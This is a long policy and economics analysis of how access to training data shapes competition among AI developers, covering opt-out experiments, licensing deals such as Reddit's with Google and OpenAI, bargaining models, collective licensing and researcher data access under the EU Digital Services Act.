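This is useful evidence about news because the researchers removed the publishers as a group. But they filtered by website, so much of the journalism stayed in the data. Before the filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with a New York Times page, and afterwards 0.267% still did, often because other sites had republished the articles. A newspaper that blocks every crawler can therefore still have its reporting in the training data.

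The tests were also a poor way to detect losses in models this small. On CommonsenseQA, which has five answers per question, both of the main models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. The slight lead of the model trained without opted-out sites comes entirely from WinoGrande, which has two answers per question. It scored 57.5% on that test, and the other model scored 52.2%. On the remaining nine tests, the model trained on everything was ahead by 0.3 points. The overall difference on these tests is probably too small to distinguish from noise. On a separate set of factual questions, however, the model trained without opted-out sites did worse with facts from tables and lists, and with statements altered to mislead it.

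Fan and colleagues found the clearest gap in medicine. They took a model trained without the opted-out sites and trained it further with nine medical sites, including WebMD, added back. After 1.7 trillion total training tokens, the added sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much shorter run, the score on the biomedical questions didn't improve. The medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the news sites tested the same way, so the amount of text may explain the gap better than its subject.

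### Newspapers in a smaller language

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares models with 7 billion parameters, trained in collaboration with the National Library of Norway. One was trained on 40 billion words of web pages, official reports, older books and similar material. Another was trained on 82 billion words, which also included books and newspapers that publishers control. The model trained with the publishers' text scored 6.7% higher on average across 28 tasks.

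The team also trained the first model for another 10,000 steps on different kinds of publishers' text. Training on newspapers alone raised its scores by 6.4%, while training on fiction alone lowered them by 1.4%. The extra training itself may account for some of the newspaper gain, but it can't explain the difference between newspapers and fiction, because both versions got the same amount.

A likely reason the results differ is that English has far more substitutes for any one source. If an English-language newspaper withdraws, hundreds of other sites cover the same events. A Norwegian newspaper may be one of very few places that wrote about a local election.

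Even so, the benefit of the publishers' text almost vanished when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model trained mainly on English. Norwegian publishers therefore have more power over someone building a Norwegian model from scratch than over someone adapting a foreign one. Mistral's developer hasn't fully disclosed its training data, so the model may already have been trained on similar Norwegian text.

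After seeing the results, some rights holders disputed the agreements covering certain newspapers, which stopped the team from releasing its models. The team then removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained replacement models, which performed as well as the originals.

### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues removed much more, excluding everything that wasn't in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Their collection draws on 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, computer code and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, but not Reddit or X. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, and compared them with models trained on unlicensed text.

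| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 72.6 | 27.6 |
| Comma, longer training | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
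| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Openly licensed text was enough for Comma to match models from 2023 with similar training budgets. But its lead over Llama 1 comes from two programming tests. Without them, Comma averages 58.9 and Llama 1 averages 59.9. Comma also benefited from newer training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

A smaller experiment does isolate it. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models in the same way on several collections. On school science questions, the model trained on openly licensed text matched one trained on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages. It did much worse on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday situation continues (39.9% against 48.2%), and on a test of practical physical knowledge (65.8% against 73.4%).

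Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which their collection covers poorly. Doubling Comma's training on the same text raised its score by less than 2 points. Qwen3 trained on 36 times as much text as Llama 1 and scored about the same. Everyday writing as a whole may therefore be indispensable for this kind of knowledge, even if no single forum or blog is.

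The supply of openly licensed text is also limited. The filtered collection contains roughly 460 billion tokens, so a developer would have to repeat it almost 80 times to match the amount of text used to train Qwen3. The supply is growing, and about half of the unfiltered collection dates from after 2019. Less is available in other languages. *The German Commons* (2025), the largest such collection in German, contains 154 billion tokens.

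Text can also be easy to download without being openly licensed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers got nearly all of its initial training data from collections that anyone can download. One commercially licensed collection supplied 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase. But many of the free collections come from ordinary web pages, whose owners may never have agreed to let their text be used for training.

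Stack Exchange shows how much the definition matters. It supplied 13% of Comma's main training mixture because its licence permits reuse, but Fan and colleagues removed its site because of its robots.txt file. A developer could respect the licence and download an existing copy without ever crawling the site.

### What small models can't show

These experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. Small models can store few rare facts, so losing a source of such facts may have no measurable effect on them.

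Fan and colleagues tested this problem with 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. Their model trained on all the data got 28.9% right, and the one trained without opted-out sites got 27.5%. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, got 89.8%. A capable model may work out some of the answers without having read the articles. Still, testing models that score barely above chance can't show much about how useful the newspaper is to a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

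*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor, while models trained with little compute do worse with it. A source that looks useless in a small experiment could therefore help a frontier model.

A short training experiment could underrate technical sources. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, tracked which texts moved models with up to 12 billion parameters towards their final state. Literature contributed more early in training, and science and technology contributed more later. However, text that moves a model towards its final state doesn't necessarily improve its test scores.

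The experiments are good evidence that developers can build a useful small model without most objectors' websites, but they don't show how much a frontier developer would lose when a source withdraws. It might lose less than the developer of a small model, because a model trained on far more text has more chances to learn the same fact elsewhere.

### Data that developers make or collect themselves

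Models still learn much of their language and general knowledge from web text. But for skills such as mathematics and programming, developers increasingly rely on later training with material they generate, commission or collect from users, which changes which data holders have power.

Synthetic data is material that an AI model generates, such as a textbook chapter rewritten as a hundred exercises with solutions. Abbott and Marar expect synthetic data to reduce the need for original data, but accept that it can't eliminate that need. Relying on it too heavily can cause "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of what people write.

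Radsch argues that synthetic data mostly helps companies that already have good data, because generating it requires a good model. This is true of a company that builds everything itself, but a start-up can generate training exercises with a model that another company has released for anyone to run, without seeing the data it was trained on. Synthetic data may therefore weaken forums and publishers while giving more power to the companies with the best models, which can forbid rivals to train on their output.

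Reinforcement-learning environments reduce the need for answers written by people. An environment is a practice task with a way to score each attempt. For programming, it might contain faulty software and a set of tests. The model tries many repairs, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to the ones that pass. The developer needs realistic tasks, reliable scoring and a lot of computing power, but doesn't need a Stack Exchange user to have solved the problem first. This works less well when no program can check the answer, as with a letter of condolence.

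Developers also pay doctors, lawyers and other experts to write example answers or grade a model's attempts. The resulting data can be expensive, and the company that bought it can keep it secret. But it is rarely a chokepoint, because a rival can hire other experts.

User interactions are harder to replace. When people correct a chatbot, ask it to try again or accept its code, they show its operator where the model succeeds and fails. Outsiders can't scrape those private conversations. A newcomer can pay testers, but the testers may not ask what millions of ordinary users ask. This data clearly meets the exclusion condition and may meet the substitutes condition. It is uncertain how much a newcomer needs it, since several companies built strong models before they had many users.

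### Stocks and flows

A stock is a fixed body of data that someone can copy once, while a flow keeps arriving and requires continuing access. Reddit's posts from 2015 are a stock, and the posts its users will write next week are part of a flow.

A data holder loses most of its practical power over data once others have copied it. After that, the data stays in use unless a court orders its removal or the developer chooses to remove it. *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, voluntarily removed text from sites that objected in their robots.txt files as of January 2025, even if a crawler had collected the text as early as 2013. Most of those sites had no technical means of forcing the removal.

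A data collection that nobody else has copied gives its holder power over who can use it. The National Library of Norway has digitised about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country, far more than a crawler could find online. If a developer gets a complete copy and releases it, the holder loses most of that power.

When developers rely on a continuing flow of data, the holder can stop supplying new data at any time. The effect on developers depends on how quickly the data they already have goes out of date. An old archive is still useful for learning English grammar, but it won't contain advice about a phone released last week. Radsch says that Reddit's constantly updated discussions give developers advantages that a fixed dataset can't. This is convincing for questions about new products and events, but less so for basic training, where developers already have years of similar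 conversation.

For recent information, the power to block page fetchers and search crawlers may matter more than the power to block training crawlers, because a chatbot can read a recent page without being retrained.

### Whether data keeps new companies out

Abbott and Marar of the free-market Mercatus Center argue that data is not currently a barrier to entry in generative AI. Developers can use free collections, buy data or make their own, and data owners have an incentive to sell to more than one customer. Extra data also brings diminishing returns, so a company with enough of the right data gains more from improving its algorithms or product.

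Their strongest evidence is that new companies entered the market. By November 2024, 17 AI laboratories had produced models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Google had its search engine, YouTube and billions of users, yet OpenAI built the leading chatbot. That would have been unlikely if Google had controlled data that every rival needed.

But those companies could use text collected when the web was more open. Their success doesn't show that a company starting in 2027 could collect the same material. Some also had rich partners that helped them overcome other obstacles, as Microsoft did for OpenAI and Amazon did for Anthropic.

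Some of the other evidence is weaker. Abbott and Marar say that anyone can scrape public posts on Facebook and Instagram, which overlooks the technical and legal barriers. They describe Grok as trained entirely on publicly available web data, although a source they quote says the data included material from X, which restricts other developers' access. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a strong model cheaply. The savings they describe came from using fewer bits per number, a better model design and less communication between chips, which reduce computing costs but don't replace a missing data source.

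Their argument about diminishing returns has a gap too. They point out that a facial recognition system will do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million from one group, which shows why the right data matters more than the amount. But if a single company holds the right data, having plenty of the wrong kind won't help its rivals.

The disagreement is partly about the word "barrier". Abbott and Marar count a cost as a barrier only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would. By that definition, an expensive dataset could keep start-ups out without being a barrier. The chokepoint test depends only on whether developers can get or replace what they need.

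Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, objects to judging each dataset separately. Radsch argues that power comes from combining a company's own data with licensed data, public web pages and synthetic data. A company can add to this data as people use its products, and can set the terms on which others get access. Google, for example, can use what it learns from search and YouTube to improve its models, then use those models in search.

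This argument is most persuasive when data sources are indispensable only as a group. If one company bought all ten cooking forums, it could threaten to withhold their data, which ten separate owners couldn't organise. But the fact that Google can combine data from many products doesn't show how much this improves its models. Radsch also counts cloud contracts and protection against lawsuits among large companies' advantages, and those could keep rivals out even if everyone had the same data.

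Licensed data is the weakest part of the case, as Radsch partly concedes. Exclusive deals between content owners and AI developers are "extraordinarily rare", and without exclusivity such data is unlikely to be decisive. High prices could still exclude start-ups, but that depends on the terms of the deals.

Search is the best example of combined power, since websites that need Google's traffic can't easily turn its crawler away. A rival would have to persuade millions of sites to admit its crawler while offering them far fewer visitors. No single site is essential to the index, but a start-up can't easily buy access to as many sites as Google has.

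User interactions could become another chokepoint. OpenAI overtook Google without Google's store of user data. ChatGPT held 61.3% of the chatbot market in the December 2025 estimate, so OpenAI probably now has the largest collection of chatbot conversations, and the next start-up will have to compete without it.

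## Private leverage: prices, deals and refusals

Private leverage is a data holder's ability to get money or favourable terms, or to weaken a rival, by granting or refusing access. It depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. A developer might fall back on another dataset, an old copy of the data or scraping. The holder might sell to someone else, or keep its readers on its own site.

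### How outside options set a price

Suppose a forum's posts would add 15 more to a developer's profit than the best substitute would. Licensing them would cost the forum 5 in lost advertising, because some readers would get their answers from the developer's chatbot instead of visiting the forum. Any price between 5 and 15 leaves both sides better off than no deal. The total gain is 15 − 5 = 10. If they split it equally, the price is 10, which covers the forum's cost of 5 and leaves it a gain of 5.

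Now suppose the developer could scrape the posts instead. After allowing for blocked requests and a possible lawsuit, it expects scraping to be worth 9. The licence now adds only 6, the gain from a deal shrinks to 1, and the price falls to 5.5. The forum's profit on the deal drops from 5 to 0.5, although its posts are as useful as before. If better barriers cut the value of scraping to 5, the licence would add 10 and the price would rise to 7.5.

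The equal split is an assumption. A forum short of cash might settle for a quarter of the gain, which would lower the price in the first example from 10 to 7.5. The example also assumes both sides know all the numbers. In practice, neither knows exactly how much a dataset will improve a model, so they may fail to agree even when a deal would help both.

### Selling the same data more than once

Data is non-rival, meaning that one company's use of it doesn't use it up. If Google trains a model on a Reddit comment, OpenAI can still train on the same comment. A data holder can therefore sell many licences at little extra cost, but each sale may make the data less valuable to the other buyers, because they compete with one another.

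Suppose four developers would each gain 8 from a dataset if all four had it, but one developer would gain 20 from having it alone. If the holder splits each gain equally with the developer, and we ignore costs, four licences earn the holder 16 and an exclusive licence earns 10. If sharing the dataset cut each developer's gain to 2 instead, four licences would earn only 4, so the holder would earn more from an exclusive licence.

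Most holders have chosen to sell to several buyers. The Associated Press made deals with OpenAI in 2023 and Google in 2025, and the picture library Shutterstock has licensed its images to several AI developers. Holders also have difficulty offering exclusive access to material that rivals have already copied from the open web.

A holder can also sell one customer the same text for several purposes. On its July 2026 earnings call, Reddit (2026) said developers use its posts for initial training, for later training that teaches models how to talk, as a search index, and for "grounding", which means giving a chatbot documents to base its answer on. Each use could have its own price, and a developer with an old copy of the posts may still need to pay for search and grounding.

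### When each holder sets its own price

Data holders that set their prices separately can also ask for too much. The French economist Augustin Cournot described this problem in 1838 with the example of copper and zinc, which are combined to make brass. If a different monopolist sells each metal, brass costs more than if one company sold both, and the two sellers together earn less than that company would.

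Suppose 90 developers each want to build a medical model that requires five datasets and is worthless if any one is missing. The most each would pay for the full set varies evenly from 0 to 90. A company that owned all five datasets would charge 45. Half the developers would buy, and the company would earn 45 × 45 = 2,025, more than at any other price.

With five separate owners, each charges 15, so the set costs 75 and only 15 developers buy it. Each owner earns 225, and together they earn 1,125. No owner can earn more by changing only its own price. Charging 10 or 20, for example, would earn it 200. If they all charged 9, each would earn 405, but any one of them could then raise its price to 27 and earn 729. An owner who raises its price drives customers away from the other four and has no reason to care about their losses.

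The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Call the highest willingness to pay V and the total price P, so the number of buyers is proportional to V − P. An owner who charges p earns p(V − P), which is greatest when p = V − P. If n owners all do this, P = n(V − P), which gives

P = nV / (n + 1).

For V = 90, the total price is 45 with one owner, 60 with two and 75 with five.

This result depends on several assumptions:

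- Every dataset is essential.
- The owners set their prices independently and at the same time.
- Each owner charges all developers the same price.
- An extra licence costs the owner nothing.
- Owners know how willingness to pay varies, but not what any particular developer would pay.

AI developers can usually do without any particular site's ordinary web text. They have built good small models without the sites that opted out, so the owners of those sites are more likely to undercut one another than to overcharge. Individual owners have more leverage in music, because a company that wants to license a recorded song for training may need permission from the record label and from the publisher of every songwriter, and any of them can block the deal.

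Developers don't seek deals with most small websites because a site's text is worth less to any one developer than the staff time needed to agree a contract. If that time cost $1,000 per contract, a developer would spend $1 billion on contracts with a million websites before paying any of them for their text.

### Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI

Reddit offers the best public record of what data licensing earns, because as a listed company it has to publish accounts. It made deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. The Google deal is reportedly worth $60 million a year, according to Fischer. Neither company has disclosed that price, but before going public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licences worth a total of $203 million over two to three years.

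Reddit reports licensing fees under "other revenue", along with smaller items such as Premium subscriptions, so the figures below are upper limits on its licensing income. The full-year figures come from Reddit's annual accounts (Reddit, 2026), and those for the latest quarter come from *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

| Period | Advertising revenue | Other revenue | Other revenue as a share of the total |
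|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $789 million | $15 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $1,185 million | $115 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $2,062 million | $140 million | 6.4% |
| July to September 2026 | $847 million | $48 million | 5.4% |

The deals added roughly $100 million a year almost at once. Since then, other revenue has kept growing, but advertising has grown much faster.

Reddit's accounts also help check the reported price. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected $118.9 million in 2026 from contracts longer than a year, mainly for content licensing. If Google pays $60 million of that, OpenAI and all the other long-term customers together pay about $59 million. Reddit expected only $24.8 million from the same contracts in 2027, about two and a half months' income at the 2026 rate. The main deals therefore probably expire early in 2027, and an analyst on the July call expected renewals around then.

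These are small sums for the buyers. At its latest quarterly rate, Google's search business takes in the annual fee that Google reportedly pays Reddit in just over two hours. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, more than 90 times all the revenue Reddit classed as "other" that year.

The gap shows that both companies could afford to pay more, but not that Reddit sold too cheaply. In the bargaining example, the price depends on how much profit the developer would lose without the licence, not on its total revenue. Google already has years of Reddit posts, which may reduce that loss.

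### Why refusing Google is difficult

In July 2026, newspapers reported that Reddit might not renew Google's licence. According to International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026), Reddit was reconsidering the deal because Google's AI summaries had reduced traffic to Reddit.

Lost traffic should raise Reddit's minimum price for a licence only if refusing the licence would bring the traffic back, and it might not. Huffman told investors that training, ordinary search links and AI summaries were "all independent decisions". If so, Reddit could stop licensing its posts for training and still lose visitors to the summaries. It might have to give up some of its place in Google's search results to keep its posts out of the summaries.

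That could be expensive. *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors were logged out in the second quarter of 2026. Huffman told Fischer that the app and logged-in users provide more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Logged-out visitors could therefore account for up to a fifth of advertising revenue, or about $170 million in the third quarter. Many of them don't come from Google, but if Reddit lost a bit more than a quarter of that money, the loss would exceed what it earns from all its data licences.

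Google's leverage over Reddit is weakening, though, because Google is sending it fewer visitors and Reddit therefore risks less by refusing Google a licence. In October, Reddit warned shareholders that its daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if visits from search engines kept declining.

Besides fees, Reddit executives want their next deals to require chatbots to credit Reddit and send users to the site when they base an answer on its posts, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). This makes sense because Reddit earns most of its money from advertising. It also makes the deals harder to value, because Reddit can't know in advance how many people will click.

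*Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) contrasts flat licences with charges per crawl, such as Cloudflare's. A flat fee gives the data holder a steadier income than charging per crawl, which gives the developer a reason to visit the site less.

The Straits Times blames the lack of new licensing deals for the 21% fall in Reddit's shares on 31 July, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Investors seem to worry more about Reddit's readers than about its licences. On the earnings call the day before the fall, one analyst told Huffman that investors saw "a user problem". In October, Reddit reported that other revenue had grown by 35%, which Rijo's comparison of two quarters suggests was its fastest rate of the year so far. The shares still fell 29% the next day, which ykevinzhang attributes to the loss of search traffic and a weaker forecast.

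Huffman also said on the July call that more companies had become interested in Reddit's data over the past year. But he didn't name any new customers, and Google and OpenAI remain the only big AI licensees that Reddit has announced.

### What publishers earn

Publishers' deals are harder to compare because most reported prices come from unnamed sources and the contracts cover different uses. Some allow training, some let a chatbot quote or summarise new articles, and many allow both.

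| Holder | Buyer | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | Reported |
| The New York Times | Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Reported |
| Informa, owner of Taylor & Francis | Microsoft and others, 2024 | More than $75 million in that year | Disclosed |
| Wiley | Several developers, year to April 2025 | $40 million | Disclosed |

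Amazon's reported payments to The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI when it signed the deal, equal about 1% of the newspaper's annual revenue. News Corp's deal averages $50 million a year, about 0.5% of its revenue. These payments help, but they won't replace advertising or subscription revenue if chatbots take a large share of a newspaper's readers.

The two academic publishers did better for their size. Wiley's $40 million was more than 2% of its revenue. One likely reason is that specialist textbooks have few substitutes and are usually behind a paywall, whereas other sites quickly rewrite news stories. Developers might still have been able to get such books without paying, since pirate libraries contain many of them.

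The published deals also make the market look better than it is. The agreements that Cloudflare counted cover a tiny fraction of the world's publishers, and deals with large payments are the most likely to make the news.

### Refusing to supply a rival

A holder that also develops AI has another reason to refuse. In the earlier example, the dataset adds 15 to a developer's profit and costs the holder 5 to license. If the holder runs a competing chatbot, it might lose another 12 when the developer's product improves. Its total cost would be 17, more than the developer gains, so no price could satisfy both sides. Refusing would be more profitable even if the holder had no wish to harm the developer.

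X is the clearest case of private leverage over training data. In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Musk said he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had been paying about $2 million a year for it. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it trains Grok on X's posts. In June 2025, X changed its developer terms to forbid others from using its API or its posts to train foundation or frontier models.

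Losing access to X's data did not stop OpenAI from building the leading chatbot. The refusal may matter more for questions about live events, since X often has the first eyewitness accounts, but a chatbot can usually find the same news elsewhere within minutes or hours.

US competition law rarely requires a company to supply its rivals, so X can probably keep its ban. The same freedom is more troubling when there is no substitute for the data. In 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk through Slack's API or using them to train language models. This hampered Glean, which helps employees search their own organisation's records, while Salesforce was selling its own AI tools. If a firm has discussed a project only on Slack, Glean's software cannot get that discussion from any other source. Salesforce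 said the change protected customers' data, but those customers had often asked Glean to index it.

### Customers leaving Scale AI

Buying a data supplier does not necessarily give a developer power over its rivals. Scale AI pays people to write and label training examples for AI developers. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

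Scale then began losing customers. Reuters reported that Google, its largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but was preparing to cut ties. OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. Customers worried more that Meta would learn from their data than that it would withhold data. For example, a supplier that receives a request for 10,000 difficult tax questions can infer that the customer's model is bad at tax.

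In July 2025, Scale laid off 200 employees, 14% of its staff. Its new chief executive said the company had expanded too fast, so the loss of customers may not be the only cause. Competitors such as Surge AI could hire the same kinds of experts, and Google and OpenAI were able to move their work. Meta's stake in Scale therefore did not let it control rivals' access to such experts, and the purchase made Scale less attractive to other customers.

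### Bargaining together

Collective licensing could reduce the cost of making thousands of contracts. One organisation licenses many holders' work for a single fee and divides the money among them. Radio stations have paid for music this way for decades. In the US, they buy blanket licences covering millions of songs from organisations such as ASCAP and BMI instead of contacting each songwriter.

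Collective licensing for AI is starting to appear. The group behind Really Simple Licensing has set up a collective to negotiate for websites, and in 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it was developing a licence for training on published text.

A collective can raise or lower prices, depending on what its members sell. If the five owners of essential medical datasets sold them together, the price of the set would fall from 75 to 45. Three times as many developers would buy it, and each owner would earn 405 instead of 225.

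The ten overlapping cooking forums, by contrast, could charge far more together than they can separately. That higher price is their main reason to form a collective, and it is also why a collective looks like a cartel to a competition authority.

US courts have allowed joint licensing more readily than joint refusals to deal. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court held that blanket music licences were not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because they made it possible to license huge numbers of songs at once and left songwriters free to sell their own licences. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. The Court treated that boycott as illegal without asking whether the lawyers had market power. Websites that jointly refused access until AI developers paid more would run a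 similar risk.

Letting members sell separately makes a collective safer under competition law but limits its leverage. If the cooking forums' collective asked for too much, a developer could make ten cheap deals with the individual forums, so the collective could charge for little more than saving the developer that trouble. To get the full value of the group, the forums would probably need a legal exemption. US news publishers sought one through the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which Congress did not pass.

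A collective also has to divide the money. Paying by the word would reward the longest documents, so a database of patents would earn far more than a small site with reliable medical advice. Paying each time a chatbot cites a page is easier to justify, but it gives nothing to writers whose work improved the model but was never cited. A collective could estimate what groups of sources contribute by testing how models perform without them, though the tests are expensive and would need the developers' help.

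### Who can pay, and who gets paid

A fee that Google earns in two hours could use up all the money a start-up has raised. Excluding the start-up is wasteful because it could use the data without leaving less for Google. The data holder could offer it a lower price or take a share of its future revenue. But negotiating with a small customer may cost more than the deal is worth, and large customers may demand the same discount. Rich developers might even prefer high prices that keep out new competitors, although there is no good evidence that Google or OpenAI has paid more for this reason.

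Developers who want to publish their training data have a bigger problem, because a holder that sells licences can't let one customer give the data away. Nobody else would then need to pay for it. Projects such as the Common Pile therefore can't use most data sold under licence, even if they can afford it. Paid licensing tends to favour companies that keep their datasets secret, and that secrecy makes their models harder for outsiders to study.

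The strongest argument for paying data holders is that it may keep useful sources going. If chatbots draw away a newspaper's readers and it gets nothing in return, it may close or put everything behind a paywall, and developers will lose its future articles too. The argument is strongest for work that someone has to fund, such as local reporting. It is weaker for Reddit, whose users write for free and whose advertising business is growing quickly.

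Those users get no share of Reddit's licensing fees. If Reddit paid them all its "other revenue" at the latest quarter's rate, they would receive about $192 million a year, or 0.7 cents for each of 27 billion posts and comments. Someone who had written 1,000 comments would get about $7 a year. So for most people, a say in how developers use their posts may be worth more than a share of the money.

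The users who write a site's content have little say in these deals. When Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a deal with OpenAI in 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their best answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of their accounts. Users had already granted the site a lasting licence to what they wrote, so they could withhold only future answers.

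Book authors do better when the publisher needs their consent. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 for each book they agreed to include in a three-year training licence, and the publisher would keep the same amount. Bloomberg reported that the buyer was Microsoft. Taylor & Francis, by contrast, made its deals without asking its academic authors individually, and some learned about them from the news. It said it would pay royalties under their existing contracts, but many academics have no right to royalties on their journal articles.

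## Rights of access imposed by law

A law can require a data holder to give access that it would otherwise refuse or sell. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does this for researchers, and competition law does it for some commercial rivals, mainly Google's.

Article 40 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counted 28 such services after the latest additions in August 2026.

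### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that people can already see on a platform, such as public posts on X. Researchers apply to the platform for this data. Paragraph 4 covers data that only the platform can see, such as which videos TikTok recommended to which users, or how people reacted when the platform tested a new feature. Researchers apply for this data to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which can order the platform to provide it.

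Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text of the article, which sets different conditions for each:

| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible on the service | Non-public data the platform holds |
| Who may apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Independent researchers affiliated to a research organisation |
| Purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, and assessing what platforms do about those risks |
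| Who decides | The platform | The regulator where the platform has its EU base |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Both groups must disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and request only the data their research requires. Vetted researchers, whom a regulator approves under paragraph 4, must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

The purpose requirement excludes a lot of ordinary social science. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), systemic risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. A linguist would probably qualify to study how drug dealers use slang to avoid TikTok's moderators, but probably not to study how slang spreads on TikTok in general.

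AI companies can't use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to get training data, because applicants must be independent of commercial interests. A university couldn't pass the data on to a developer either, since it may use the data only for research on systemic risks. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) attributes some of the platforms' recent restrictions to a wish to stop competing AI providers from training on their data. Even if that is a good reason to refuse rivals, it is a poor reason to refuse researchers who have to meet these conditions.

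### One application for TikTok's data

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe what happened to one of the first applications under paragraph 4 in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how money had affected what voters saw during the 2024 Romanian presidential election. TikTok influencers had apparently promoted candidates without disclosing that they were paid.

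The team asked for some public posts that TikTok's research API didn't deliver reliably. It also asked for non-public material, including user-reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators.

The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU opened its online portal for these requests. It sent the application to the Dutch regulator, which could give only a non-binding opinion. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the decision belonged to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which is responsible for most of the largest platforms.

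The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) fills in the technical details of Article 40. Applicants must describe the data, the planned research, the privacy and security risks, and how they will reduce those risks. The regulator then has 80 working days to decide, though it can take longer if it gives reasons.

The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026. It found that the team had failed five of the seven conditions:

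- The researchers hadn't proved their affiliation.
- They hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They hadn't shown that they could meet the security requirements.
- They hadn't justified the data and time periods they asked for.
- They hadn't explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when they did.

The first failure arose because the team sent proof of full-time employment in a language other than English or Irish, the only two that Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists as acceptable. Both universities did employ their researchers full time. Other failures are harder to put down to paperwork. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, saying they had prepared the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure. They had also applied before the regulator published its guidance for applicants.

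A refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review under Irish law, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

### From approval to delivery

There is no public record of an application that went all the way to delivery, so the later stages can only be described from the rules. If the Irish regulator had approved the TikTok application, this would have followed:

1. The regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" with a deadline and conditions for access, and published a summary on the portal.
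2. TikTok would have had 15 days to ask for changes.
3. The regulator would have had 15 days to accept or reject them.
4. If TikTok still disagreed, it could have asked for mediation within five working days.
5. TikTok would have given the researchers the data, with any documentation they needed to understand it, and notified the regulator within three working days.

Mediation must start within 20 working days and can last up to 40. The platform pays for it, the regulator can decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. If every stage took the maximum time, a team would wait about 33 weeks, even without an extension. Platforms can also go to court. The law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, notes that a platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to challenge the request in the Irish courts soon after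 receiving it.

### When a platform can object

A platform can ask to change a request under paragraph 4 only if it does not have the data, or if sharing the data may create significant weaknesses in its security or in its protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it has to propose another way to meet the researchers' needs.

The delegated act limits the second objection. According to its introduction, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get access, not an automatic reason to refuse it. For example, if researchers ask how TikTok's algorithm weighs likes against viewing time, TikTok could argue that they should see this only on a secure system, but it couldn't refuse merely because competitors would also want the information.

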